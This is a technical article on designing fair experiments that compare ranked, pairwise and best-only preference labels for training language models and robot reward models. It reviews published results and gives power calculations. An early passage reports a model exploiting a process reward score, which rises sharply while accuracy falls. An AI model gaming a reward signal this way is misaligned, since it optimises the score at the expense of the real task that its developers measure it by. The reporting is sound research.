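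In medicine, G3PO averaged 65.2 percent on multiple-choice questions, compared with 62.7 for GRPO. When judging whether clinical trials had a risk of bias, it averaged 59.5 percent, compared with 57.7 for GRPO and 54.7 for GOPO. Here GRPO used correctness and GOPO used process scores, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of ranks from the effect of additional information.

The correctness part of the ranking comes from known answers, but the source of the preference part is less clear. Pronesti and colleagues say that process reward models generally learn from human preferences, but do not say who or what labelled the data for the two they used.

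Checking correctness first also limits how far a model can exploit the process score. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the average process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 under GRPO with both rewards, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Under G3PO, the process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. But G3PO relies completely on the checker, so a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects ranks below every accepted one, however good its reasoning. And when every response in a group is wrong, the one with the best process score still gets an advantage of 2.

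## Designing a fair comparison of ranked and unranked feedback

An experiment on ranked feedback can easily change two things at once. MPO beat DPO, but it also learned from more responses per prompt. GOPO's advantages were both larger and more evenly spaced than GRPO's. A fair trial changes only one thing, and planning it takes nine steps.

### Step 1: State the question

"Does ranking help?" can be a question about the order itself, annotators' time or a loss function. Each question needs its own trial, with different arms (the versions that a trial compares).

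| Question | What differs between arms | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| What is the order worth? | How much of each ranking the learner gets | Prompts, responses, judges' opinions, probability model |
| What is an annotator hour worth? | What annotators do | Total annotator time, source of the responses |
| What is a loss function worth? | The loss | The labels |

A comparison of loss functions can easily be misreported as a comparison of types of feedback. Haldar and colleagues compared DPO with the Plackett–Luce loss over the same number of training steps, as a test of pairwise against ranked alignment. Each DPO step covered 160 pairs, and each Plackett–Luce step covered 16 rankings of five responses. A ranking of five implies ten pairs, so both arms apparently learned from the same rankings. The Plackett–Luce arm recovered the order slightly better, which is evidence about the loss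 but not about whether rankings are worth collecting, because both arms used them.

### Step 2: Coarsen one set of rankings

To measure how much the order helps, the experimenter has people rank every group once, then derives the top-2 rankings, good/bad splits, best-only labels and unlabelled groups from those rankings. All the conditions then share the same prompts, responses and judging mistakes. Tang and Feng made their top-k and best-only labels this way, although a reward model supplied the rankings.

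Coarsened labels can still contain information they should not. For example, finding the best and worst responses in a group takes more than one comparison, so a pairwise arm should use two responses drawn at random. The good/bad split needs a fixed number of good responses. If the experimenter instead cuts each group at the largest gap in scores, the split also reveals information about how far apart the scores are.

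Filtering the groups causes a similar problem. Haldar and colleagues kept only groups with clear gaps between neighbouring responses, which left 2,279 of 3,854. Someone who collected best-only labels could not apply this filter, and the results may not hold for groups that are hard to rank. The mix of responses also affects the comparison. One of the five sources in that dataset was a much weaker model, which came last in 80 percent of groups before filtering. Responses sampled from a single model would be closer in quality and harder to order.

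The unlabelled arm needs a different kind of training, because its preference loss is always zero. The simplest solution is to fine-tune the initial model on all five responses to every prompt, use the result as the unlabelled arm, and start every other arm from it. CH-Wang and colleagues could not start all their arms from the same model. Most began from a model fine-tuned on improved responses, but the arm with ordinary comparisons began from the original model. This probably did little harm, because human judges rated the two starting models almost equally (1,377 and 1,383), but a trial should not have to rely on different starting models being equally good.

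### Step 3: Collect labels separately under equal time

A study that compares the value of ranked and unranked feedback per annotator hour must have annotators produce each kind of label separately. Reducing rankings to their top responses is not enough, because annotators who only have to name the best response may stop reading carefully once one looks good enough, and so may choose a different response from the one they would rank first.

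Good/bad marks can order fewer pairs of responses when annotators give them directly than when they are derived from a ranking. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) points out that a person's ratings order two items only if that person's threshold falls between them. Suppose annotators give each of five responses a thumbs-up independently with probability 0.8. In about a third of groups, all five get a thumbs-up, and the average group has 3.2 pairs in which one response is marked good and the other bad. If the marks instead come from a ranking, with the top two responses marked good, every group has six such pairs.

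With the reading and decision times assumed earlier for long responses, 500 annotator hours yield about 1,580 full rankings of five, 1,880 best-only labels or 4,300 pairs. A real trial should use measured times. CH-Wang and colleagues logged the time for each item and excluded outliers to remove breaks and distractions. That is sensible for estimating a typical time, but the budget should be set in paid hours because a tiring format may cause more breaks.

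Randomly assigning annotators to formats prevents the most skilled people from all ending up with the same one. Alternatively, each person can work in every format, in random order and with different prompts for each. Hourly pay is better than pay per label, which rewards haste.

This trial and the previous one overlap on 200 groups, for which two people each rank the responses and a third names only the best. If the third person agrees with a ranking's first place about as often as the two rankings agree on first place, coarsened labels are a reasonable substitute for direct ones. At this sample size, the check reliably detects only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

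### Step 4: Keep one probability model

The Plackett–Luce model gives a likelihood for every label in the trial, including the good/bad split. If every arm is trained with this likelihood, the arms differ only in their labels. Training the good/bad arm with KTO or MPO instead would also change the loss.

The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of label. In Tang and Feng's AlpacaEval 2 results, training on the same pairs with the Mallows-RMJ loss instead of DPO raised the win rate by 8.5 points. Keeping that loss and switching from pairs to top-2 rankings added another 4.3. A reader who compared only DPO on pairs with Mallows-RMJ on top-2 rankings would wrongly attribute all 12.8 points to the ranking.

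Repeating the comparison under a second probability model is a useful check. Under Plackett–Luce, last place is stronger evidence than first place, which may not be true of real judges. If a full ranking beats a best-only label under Plackett–Luce but not under a model with symmetric noise, the advantage may come from this assumption about judges.

### Step 5: Decide what to equalise

The four arms that label whole groups are easy to match. They contain the same groups, and their losses process all five responses in each group, so they automatically have equal numbers of prompts, responses, tokens and training steps.

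This is no longer possible when one arm uses separate pairs. Suppose the ranking arm has 1,000 groups of five, each response has 300 tokens, and each training step covers 20 rankings or 20 pairs. The table shows how many pairs are needed to match the ranking arm on each measure. Annotator hours are again based on the times assumed for long responses.

| What the pairwise arm matches | Pairs | Responses | Tokens | Steps | Annotator hours |
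|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ranking arm) | – | 5,000 | 1.5 million | 50 | 316 |
| Prompts and steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.6 million | 50 | 116 |
| Responses and tokens | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1.5 million | 125 | 291 |
| Annotator time | 2,718 | 5,436 | 1.6 million | 136 | 316 |
| Fisher information, equal rewards | 5,433 | 10,866 | 3.3 million | 272 | 632 |
| Implied comparisons | 10,000 | 20,000 | 6.0 million | 500 | 1,164 |

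No row matches the ranking arm in every column. Putting 50 pairs in each step would reduce the second option to 50 steps, but each step would then average over 50 prompts instead of 20.

Which row to use depends on the research question. In a trial of the order itself, the pairwise arm should match the other arm on prompts and steps. In a trial of annotator time, it should match on hours, and the report should state how much computation each arm used. In a trial of loss functions, both arms have the same labels, so they can be matched on either steps or computation.

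Repeating a comparison with a different number of pairs can show whether that number affects the result. CH-Wang and colleagues' richest method turned annotators' criticisms into 1,303 pairs, while their other methods had 277. When they cut the 1,303 pairs to 277, the model's rating from human judges fell only from 1,634 to 1,620, so the number of pairs explained little of the method's advantage.

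An experimenter who drops some pairs should choose them at random, because changing the balance of the comparisons can change what DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, so it cannot fit every preference. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO produced a policy with an average reward of 1.17. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five of each other pair, the average was 0.90, less than the 1.00 from picking at random.

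### Step 6: Tune every arm equally

Haldar and colleagues used one learning rate and one value of β for all methods. This can make the comparison unfair, because the same settings can suit one method better than another. When all implicit rewards are equal, the gradient from a full ranking of five responses is 1.8 times as large as the gradient from a best-only label. The methods also differ in how far they move the model from the reference model at a given β.

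Each arm should get the same number of tuning runs over the same range of settings, for instance four learning rates with three values of β. If an arm's best setting is at the edge of the range, the range should be wider for every arm.

The experimenter has to choose the settings on validation prompts, separate from the test prompts. Otherwise, each extra setting tried gives an arm another chance to score well by luck. On 805 test prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.76 points. If all settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of ten will appear 2.7 points better than it is on average, and the best of three 1.5 points better.

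CH-Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose among four losses for each arm. DPO was best for ordinary comparisons, and a different loss was best for the rest. This is the right way to find the best result each kind of data can give, but a trial that tests only the effect of order needs the same probability model throughout.

### Step 7: Add controls

A shuffled ranking trains the model to treat the responses as equal, which makes it a poor control for "no ranking". A pair in random order, like a tie broken at random, pushes the two implicit rewards together on average, whereas an unlabelled pair doesn't push them in either direction.

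The implicit rewards are all zero at the start of training, so a shuffled arm has no reward gaps to shrink and mostly stays near the starting model. The difference between shuffling pairs and leaving them unlabelled appears once other data move the rewards. If 30 percent of pairs are in random order, a true reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.67 in the fitted model, whereas leaving those pairs unlabelled would keep it at 1.

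*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how much wrong labels harm a language model trained with DPO. The model's win rate against one trained with DPO on clean labels was 45.9 percent when a tenth of the preferences were reversed and 34.5 percent when three tenths were. Reversing 30 percent of pairs is equivalent to shuffling 60 percent, since half of the shuffled pairs come out right. Because the comparison was with a model trained on clean labels, it does not show how much better the model would have been if the bad pairs had been left out.

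The same mistake can occur in a best-only arm, where the loss should include only the first choice, A over the other four responses. An experimenter might instead keep A first, shuffle B, C, D and E, and apply the full-ranking loss to avoid changing the code. If the model correctly scores B one point above C, training on their random order pushes B's score down and C's up.

An arm trained on shuffled rankings is still worth including as a check on the rest of the experiment. It should end up close to the starting model. If it clearly improves, something other than the order is responsible, such as a change in response length.

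Other controls test the measurement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference to find. It also includes changes with a known effect and sets limits in advance for how small a difference must be to count as equivalent. A trial of rankings should first compare two sets of answers from one arm, which should each win about half the time. It could also include an arm with 30 percent of its preferences reversed. If the trial can't distinguish that arm from the one with full rankings, it probably can't detect the value of an ordering either.

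An arm that ranks responses by length alone is also useful. Its win rate shows how much an evaluation rewards long answers.

### Step 8: Choose the outcomes

The main outcome should be which of the trained models' responses to new prompts people prefer. The judges should be different people from the annotators, because a model can learn the habits of a few individuals. Judge models are cheaper and can cover more prompts, but they should not include the reward model that supplied or checked the training labels.

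Every comparison should report the average response length and a win rate adjusted for length. In Tang and Feng's results, the top-2 version of Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 12.8 points on the raw win rate and by 0.7 points after adjustment. The results should include both win rates because a longer answer can be better, so the adjustment may remove some real quality.

A judge can also miss damage from training. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) fine-tuned a model to teach computer science in Chinese. A judge model compared two versions on 144 prompts, and each version won 61 times. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions, one version scored 70.8 percent and the other 67.9 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The developers had already discarded the higher-scoring version because of the tie. Adding a test with known answers to any trial takes little extra work.

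#### Recovery of the order

A trial can also test whether a model orders new groups as people do. The simplest measure is the share of pairs in the right order. Kendall's τ, another common measure, is twice this share minus 1 when there are no ties, so reporting both adds no information. The share of groups in which the model puts the best response first can favor a different method. In the largest model for which Haldar and colleagues report full results, the total-variation version of f-RPO ordered the most pairs correctly (70.0 percent). But it put the best response first in 28.4 percent of groups, compared with 30.5 percent for Plackett–Luce and 29.3 percent before any preference training.

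We can rank a language model's responses by probability or by implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability. This difference explains why Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60 percent of pairs.

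Much of the explanation lies in the reference model. Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model makes the rejected response. Chen and colleagues proved that DPO corrects the order by probability only when its loss on the pair falls to

−log σ(β × c)

Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. With β at 0.1, DPO orders a pair with c = 0 correctly once the pair's loss falls below 0.69, which is where training starts. The loss must fall below 0.31 when c = 10 and below 0.007 when c = 50, and long responses can have values of c this large. In one experiment, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time its validation loss was lowest.

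Later results are higher on some tests. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, measured accuracies of 65 to 82 percent for DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback. Their method, which gives more weight to wrongly ordered pairs, reached 77 to 84 percent. On RM-Bench, a harder test, every method they reported averaged below 60 percent. DPO got about 90 percent of pairs right when the better response also had the better style, but only 13 to 19 percent when its style was worse.

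In 2026, Haldar and colleagues reported accuracies of 69 to 70 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters. It had scored 68 percent before preference training, so most of the accuracy came from the starting model. A trial should therefore report the gain over the starting model, measured by both probability and implicit reward.

Measuring whether a model ranks responses in the preferred order cannot replace testing the responses it writes. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's responses rose together early in DPO training, but the win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

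The same applies when the labels train a separate reward model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 13 different reward models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These figures are approximate because the study used another reward model in place of the true reward. Shang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation partly to ranking mistakes that do little harm. If a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one but scores both below the average for the language model's responses, training generally does not favour the worse response, yet the mistake counts fully against accuracy. Ignoring such mistakes usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but the correlation could still be weak. The trial should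 therefore run reinforcement learning with each arm's reward model and compare the resulting language models.

### Step 9: Plan the statistics

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of √(0.25 / 805), or 1.76 points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.49 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors, or 7.0 points. Many published differences between labels or losses are smaller than that.

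When two models answer the same prompts, their results usually aren't independent, because some prompts are easy for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each prompt. If both win rates have the same standard error SE, and their results have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

SE × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Smallest detectable gap with 805 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 3 points |
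|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points | 4,360 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 points | 3,050 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 2,180 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 points | 1,310 |

Pairing costs nothing except keeping the result for each prompt. A small pilot can estimate the correlation.

A judge can also compare two arms directly, without a reference answer. Zhang and Fan calculated that it takes 786 prompts to distinguish a win rate of 55 percent from 50 percent. The number rises to 983 if a fifth of the comparisons end in a tie or in a verdict that changes with the order of presentation. In their data, the order changed the verdict in about 12 percent of comparisons between clearly different models and in up to 21.5 percent between similar ones. They dropped undecided comparisons from the analysis. Counting each one as half a win for both models has the same power and doesn't exaggerate the gap between them.

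#### Seeds, answers and judges

These calculations treat each trained model as fixed, but training the same arm again with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. Suppose the true win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one seed per arm, 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable gap then rises from 4.9 points to 7.7. With five seeds per arm, it is 5.6 points.

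Published error bars often cover the uncertainty from the choice of prompts or from the training seed, but not both. Haldar and colleagues trained with five seeds, but their standard errors for ranking accuracy don't include the uncertainty from having only 369 test groups. The standard errors in Tang and Feng's tables reflect the choice of prompts but not of seed. Resampling both prompts and seeds gives an interval that covers both sources.

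More answers per prompt also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers can greatly increase statistical power. Asking a judge to repeat a judgment helps less. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model leaderboard were indistinguishable, mainly because the number of prompts was limited.

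Results from the same prompt are not independent evidence, and neither are the ten pairs in a test group. With 369 groups of five, treating all 3,690 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.82 points for a model that orders responses at random, but the correct value is 1.06. Averaging within each group before computing the standard error avoids this mistake.

Using several judges shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge. On Arena-Hard, Tang and Feng's top-2 arm scored 4.6 points above DPO with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.1 points below it with GPT-5-mini. Experimenters should name the main judge in advance and report the results from every judge.

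#### Many comparisons and null results

Five arms make ten pairs, and testing each pair on two benchmarks with two judges takes 40 tests. At a 5 percent significance threshold, two of those tests would be significant by chance on average even if all the arms were equal. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison, including those the experimenter might leave out of a paper. The correction makes each test stricter. With ten comparisons, the strictest threshold drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the smallest detectable gap grows by 30 percent.

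Testing the comparisons in a fixed sequence avoids much of this problem. The experimenter first tests full rankings against best-only labels at the 5 percent level, and moves to the next comparison only if the result is significant. The experimenter must choose the order of the tests before anyone sees the results.

Concluding that ordering adds nothing requires more than a non-significant result. The confidence interval must be narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter. Showing that two equal arms differ by less than 3 points takes about 2,380 prompts at a correlation of 0.5, before allowing for variation between seeds.

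### A trial plan

This plan tests the value of the order of the responses and then, if money allows, the value of an annotator hour. The hour estimates are again for long responses, and the statistics are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Main question | Does a full ranking train a better model than a best-only label from the same ranking? |
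| Responses | Sample five responses to each of 2,500 prompts from the model to be trained, and shuffle them on the screen |
| Labels | Have people rank every group (about 790 hours); use 2,000 groups for training, 200 for validation and 300 for testing |
| Arms | Full ranking, top-2 ranking, split with two good, best-only label, one random pair, unlabelled |
| Start | Fine-tune one model on all the training responses; begin every arm from it, and stop there for the unlabelled arm |
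| Loss | Plackett–Luce likelihood of each label; repeat the main comparison with a second probability model |
| Equalised | Prompts and training steps in all labelled arms; responses and tokens in all but the pairwise arm |
| Tuning | Try the same 12 settings in each labelled arm and choose on validation data |
| Seeds | Train each labelled arm five times with the chosen settings, and more often if a pilot shows greater variation |
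| Controls | Shuffled rankings, 30 percent of preferences reversed, ranking by length, and two samples from one arm |
| Main outcome | Win rate against a fixed reference on 2,400 new prompts, with one judge model named in advance and both orders of presentation |
| Human check | New judges compare full-ranking and best-only responses directly on 1,000 prompts |
| Other outcomes | Length, length-adjusted win rate, a second judge model, a test with known answers, and recovery of the order in the 300 test groups |
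| Analysis | Take differences by prompt, resample prompts and seeds together, count ties as half, and test in a fixed sequence |
| Decision | Call the order useful if the interval for the gap lies above zero, and unimportant if it lies within 4 points of zero on both sides; otherwise call the result inconclusive |
| Power | 80 percent for a true gap of about 4 points |
| Second trial | Spend the 633 hours that the 2,000 training rankings took on about 2,380 direct best-only labels, and again on about 5,440 pairs, with annotators assigned at random |

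## What published comparisons found, and how far they can be trusted

Nobody appears to have published a trial like the one planned above. In most comparisons, a model or a script supplied the labels, and the researchers often changed the loss or the number of responses along with the kind of label. Separating these changes still gives some idea of how much an ordering helps.

### More responses or more order

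Tang and Feng came closest to isolating the effect of the order. Llama-3-8B generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a Skywork reward model ranked them. Tang and Feng then reduced the rankings to less detailed labels and trained on each kind of label with the same Mallows-RMJ loss. They also tried groups of three responses. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

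| Responses in the group | Label | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pair (best and worst of five) | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 3 | Best-only | 50.5 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| 3 | Top-2, a full ranking | 49.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| 5 | Best-only | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 5 | Top-2 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| 5 | Top-3 | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| 5 | Top-4, a full ranking | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

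A top-4 ranking of five responses leaves only one unranked, so it is a full ranking. The table therefore contains two direct comparisons of full rankings with best-only labels. On the raw AlpacaEval win rate, the full ranking was 0.8 points worse with three responses and 0.1 points worse with five. On Arena-Hard, it was 0.6 and 1.1 points better, but both differences are within the margin of error of about two points. Under Plackett–Luce with equal rewards, a full ranking of five carries 3.4 times as much information as a best-only label, but the extra information made little difference to the trained model's scores.

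The top-2 ranking has the highest AlpacaEval win rate, but its lead could easily be luck. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed in the trial plan, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Top-2 is 2.6 standard errors ahead of the pair, but only 1.1 ahead of best-only. If the four labels on five responses were equally good, the highest score would still be 1.2 points above their mean on average, and top-2 is only 1.0 points above it.

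Tang and Feng suggest that longer rankings may add noise or overburden annotators. Here a reward model supplied the labels, so only the noise could have mattered. The loss may also be a reason. When the label gives only the best response, A, Mallows-RMJ compares A with all four others. When the label is a full ranking, it compares A only with the second-ranked response, B, so the longer label replaces some comparisons instead of just adding to them.

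The comparison between pairs and groups is also hard to interpret. Each pair consists of the best and worst of five responses, and human annotators would need nearly as long to pick those two as to rank all five. The runs that used groups also trained on more text and for more than twice as long.

The same problem affects Tang and Feng's result on data efficiency. The top-2 version, trained on about 40 percent of the prompts, matched DPO trained on all of them. But the top-2 version used five responses per prompt and DPO used two, so both runs processed about the same amount of text. The two runs also used different losses.

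Haldar and colleagues varied the size of the ranked group and found that larger groups helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recover the order of new responses. Each increase added both a response and a place in the ranking. The experiment didn't test the same groups with only the best response labelled, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra responses and how much from ranking them.

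### Length and the choice of judge

Tang and Feng also trained with the Plackett–Luce loss, which is the same as the DPO loss when there are only two responses. With this loss, replacing one pair with a best-only label on five responses raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 40.2 to 48.1 percent, more than any other change of label in the study. Adjusted for length, the rates were 41.2 and 41.3 percent. Training on the extra responses apparently made the model write longer answers, which the judge preferred. Labeling the second-best response as well lowered the raw rate slightly, to 47.7 percent.

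With Mallows-RMJ, top-2 still led best-only by 2.8 points after the length adjustment. The reported standard errors for these adjusted rates are about 0.3 points, but they leave out variation between training runs. If seed variation is 1.5 points, as the trial plan assumes, two runs on equally good labels would typically differ by about 2 points. SimPO, a pairwise method that corrects for response length, had the highest adjusted rate for Llama, at 44.2.

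A different judge changed the conclusion about groups. The next table gives Arena-Hard win rates for the same trained models under two judges.

| Loss | Label | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | Pair (DPO) | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Plackett–Luce | Best-only | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Plackett–Luce | Top-2 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Pair | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best-only | 36.3 | 25.4 |
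| Mallows-RMJ | Top-2 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

With GPT-5-mini, pairs scored highest under both losses. This removes most of the support for groups on this benchmark, but it is not good evidence that pairs are better, because the margins of error are 1.3 to 2 points.

A larger test used 1,961 prompts from the same source as the training data and compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, again with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Models trained with Mallows-RMJ won 66.3 percent of comparisons when trained on pairs, 67.6 percent when trained on groups with only the best response labeled, and 68.9 percent when trained on groups with the top two ranked. Models trained with Plackett–Luce won 62.4, 64.6 and 64.0 percent. Training on groups helped slightly under both losses, but also identifying the second-best response helped only under Mallows-RMJ.

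Tang and Feng also compared the top-2 version of Mallows-RMJ with DPO and SimPO on two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Top-2 beat DPO on the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 3.7 and 17.7 points, respectively. These results show that the method works on other models, but the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the loss because both changed.

### Whole rankings and the pairs they imply

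Someone who has rankings can train on each one whole or on the pairs it implies. In Tang and Feng's test, training on whole rankings worked much better. Plackett–Luce on whole top-2 rankings had a win rate of 47.7 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.5 percent for DPO on all seven pairs from each of the same rankings. DPO on all seven pairs also did worse than DPO on a single pair, which had a win rate of 40.2 percent. In the larger test, DPO's win rate was 52.0 percent with the seven pairs and 62.4 percent with the single pair.

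Adding correct comparisons should not do this much damage. Tang and Feng seem to have treated the pairs from each ranking as separate examples, which can cause overfitting. Zhao and colleagues had much better results with all pairs than with one. Tang and Feng's result is therefore a reason to be careful about how to train on implied pairs, but only weak evidence against using them.

Haldar and colleagues trained both arms for the same number of steps. They then ranked five fixed responses by the average log-probability per token that each model assigned to them, and compared each ranking with the reward model's. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

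| Model | Before training | DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce | f-RPO, total variation | f-RPO, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 | 0.483 |

Plackett–Luce did slightly better than DPO at every model size. For the smallest model, the gain of 0.013 means that the share of pairs in the right order rose by about half a percentage point. Switching from Plackett–Luce to the better version of f-RPO, with the same rankings, made 4 to 20 times as much difference as switching from DPO to Plackett–Luce.

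The gain for the smallest model looks reliable by the paper's standard errors, but those errors leave out the uncertainty from having only 369 test groups. If a model orders five responses at random, the correlation in one group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over 369 groups has a standard error of 0.026. Comparing two models on the same groups reduces this error, but even if their results had a correlation of 0.9, the difference would have a standard error of 0.012. Plackett–Luce's lead of 0.013 is barely larger than that. The 0.052 lead of f-RPO with reverse KL over Plackett–Luce is much more reliable.

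The filter for clear gaps and the one much weaker writer also made the test groups unusually easy to order. Before filtering, that writer's responses had an average rank of 4.64, where 5 is last. A model that always put this writer last and ordered the others at random would have an average correlation of 0.41. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's correlation of 0.45 to 0.49 may therefore come from recognising this writer's responses.

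Haldar and colleagues tested whether better ordering leads to better writing by comparing each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval prompts with the same model's answers before training. The total-variation version of f-RPO won between 55 and 95 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and Plackett–Luce won between 49 and 69 percent. These win rates are not adjusted for length, although the judge had instructions not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. The test did not include pairwise DPO, so the study gives no evidence that ranked training produces better answers than pairwise training.

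Katkuri and colleagues tested the same choice on a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that reads both images and text, ranked several images of the robot's work by how close the task was to completion. They trained a reward model on these rankings, either whole, using the Plackett–Luce model, or split into pairs. The robot succeeded in 52 percent of attempts with whole rankings and 54 percent with split ones, averaged over three tasks and three group sizes.

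Whole rankings seemed clearly better in one of nine comparisons, the button-pressing task with rankings of five. The success rate was 26 percent with whole rankings and 7 percent without them, with a p-value of 0.045. Correcting for nine tests raised the p-value to 0.405.

The experiment could have missed even a large difference between the methods, because results varied widely between seeds. In the door-closing task with rankings of four, the five success rates for Plackett–Luce were 50, 10, 100, 80 and 0 percent. The methods would have to differ by about 70 percentage points in this task for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and by about 50 points in the drawer-opening task.

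### The same number of questions

Katkuri and colleagues also trained some robots with rewards learned from separate pairs, keeping the number of judgements the same in each arm. Each robot's reward model received four new judgements per round, or 728 in a full run. With rankings of five images, these judgements covered 3,640 images and implied 7,280 pairs, while in the pairwise arms they covered 1,456 images and gave at most 728 pairs. The table shows the trained robots' success rates, in percent.

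| Judgement | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| One pair, after describing both images | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |
| Ranking of three, whole | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Ranking of three, split | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Ranking of four, whole | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Ranking of four, split | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Ranking of five, whole | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
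| Ranking of five, split | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
| True reward, no judge | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 |

Pairs did as well as rankings or better in the drawer task, although each ranking should have given as much information as several pairs. This task was too easy to separate the methods, since even the true reward produced only 86 percent. In the other two tasks, every learned reward did far worse than the true one, so something other than the type of label was probably limiting the robots' performance.

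The choice of images is one possible explanation. Katkuri and colleagues picked images at random from everything the robot had done, so a group could contain several that looked nearly the same. The prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle. The method that first described both images allowed "unsure" as an answer, and the researchers dropped those pairs.

In a small follow-up on the drawer task, the judge ranked only one group of three images per round. Success averaged 27 percent when the researchers chose the images at random and 93 percent when they chose images from different stages of the task. This comparison had only three seeds, but all three improved, by 35 to 85 percentage points. Changing the label or loss in the main experiment never made as large a difference.

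Sorting is another way to use a fixed number of questions. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built ranked lists from pairwise comparisons. Their method, LiRE, has a judge compare each new clip of a robot with a clip in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the right place. If the judge considers two clips equal, they share a place.

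With 500 comparisons, LiRE sorted about 240 clips into five lists, which implied preferences for about 5,700 pairs. The standard method used 500 independent pairs, with up to 1,000 different clips. A script answered the comparisons by looking up the true reward. On eight robot tasks, robots trained with LiRE succeeded 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 40 percent for those trained with independent pairs. With 1,000 comparisons, the averages were 83 and 44 percent.

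Only part of this gap comes from the lists, because LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

P(A beats B) = r(A) / (r(A) + r(B))

where every reward is positive. This is the Bradley–Terry model with exp(r) renamed r. The formula can describe the same choices, but the robot now maximises the exponential of the old reward, which stretches the gaps between good clips. Choi, Jung and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using 500 comparisons each time.

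| Comparisons | Reward formula | Close a box | Turn a dial | Pull a lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Bradley–Terry | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| Ranked lists | Bradley–Terry | 23 | 66 | 58 |
| Independent pairs | LiRE's | 11 | 77 | 70 |
| Ranked lists | LiRE's | 52 | 79 | 96 |

On average, the lists added 12 points with the Bradley–Terry formula and 23 with LiRE's. Longer lists also tended to work better. With the formula and number of comparisons fixed, success at pulling the lever rose from 70 percent with independent pairs to 93 percent when each list used 20 comparisons, and to 99 percent when a single list used all 500.

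This is the strongest published evidence for ordering under an equal budget of comparisons. It is stronger than the Fisher calculation suggests, since that calculation gives a ranking of five slightly less information per decision than separate pairs. One likely reason for LiRE's success is that the script's answers were almost always consistent, so nearly all of the thousands of implied pairs were correct. Binary search also leads to comparisons between clips of similar quality, which random pairs seldom provide. But choosing difficult pairs was not enough by itself. OPRL, which selects pairs on which several reward models disagree, averaged only 43 percent.

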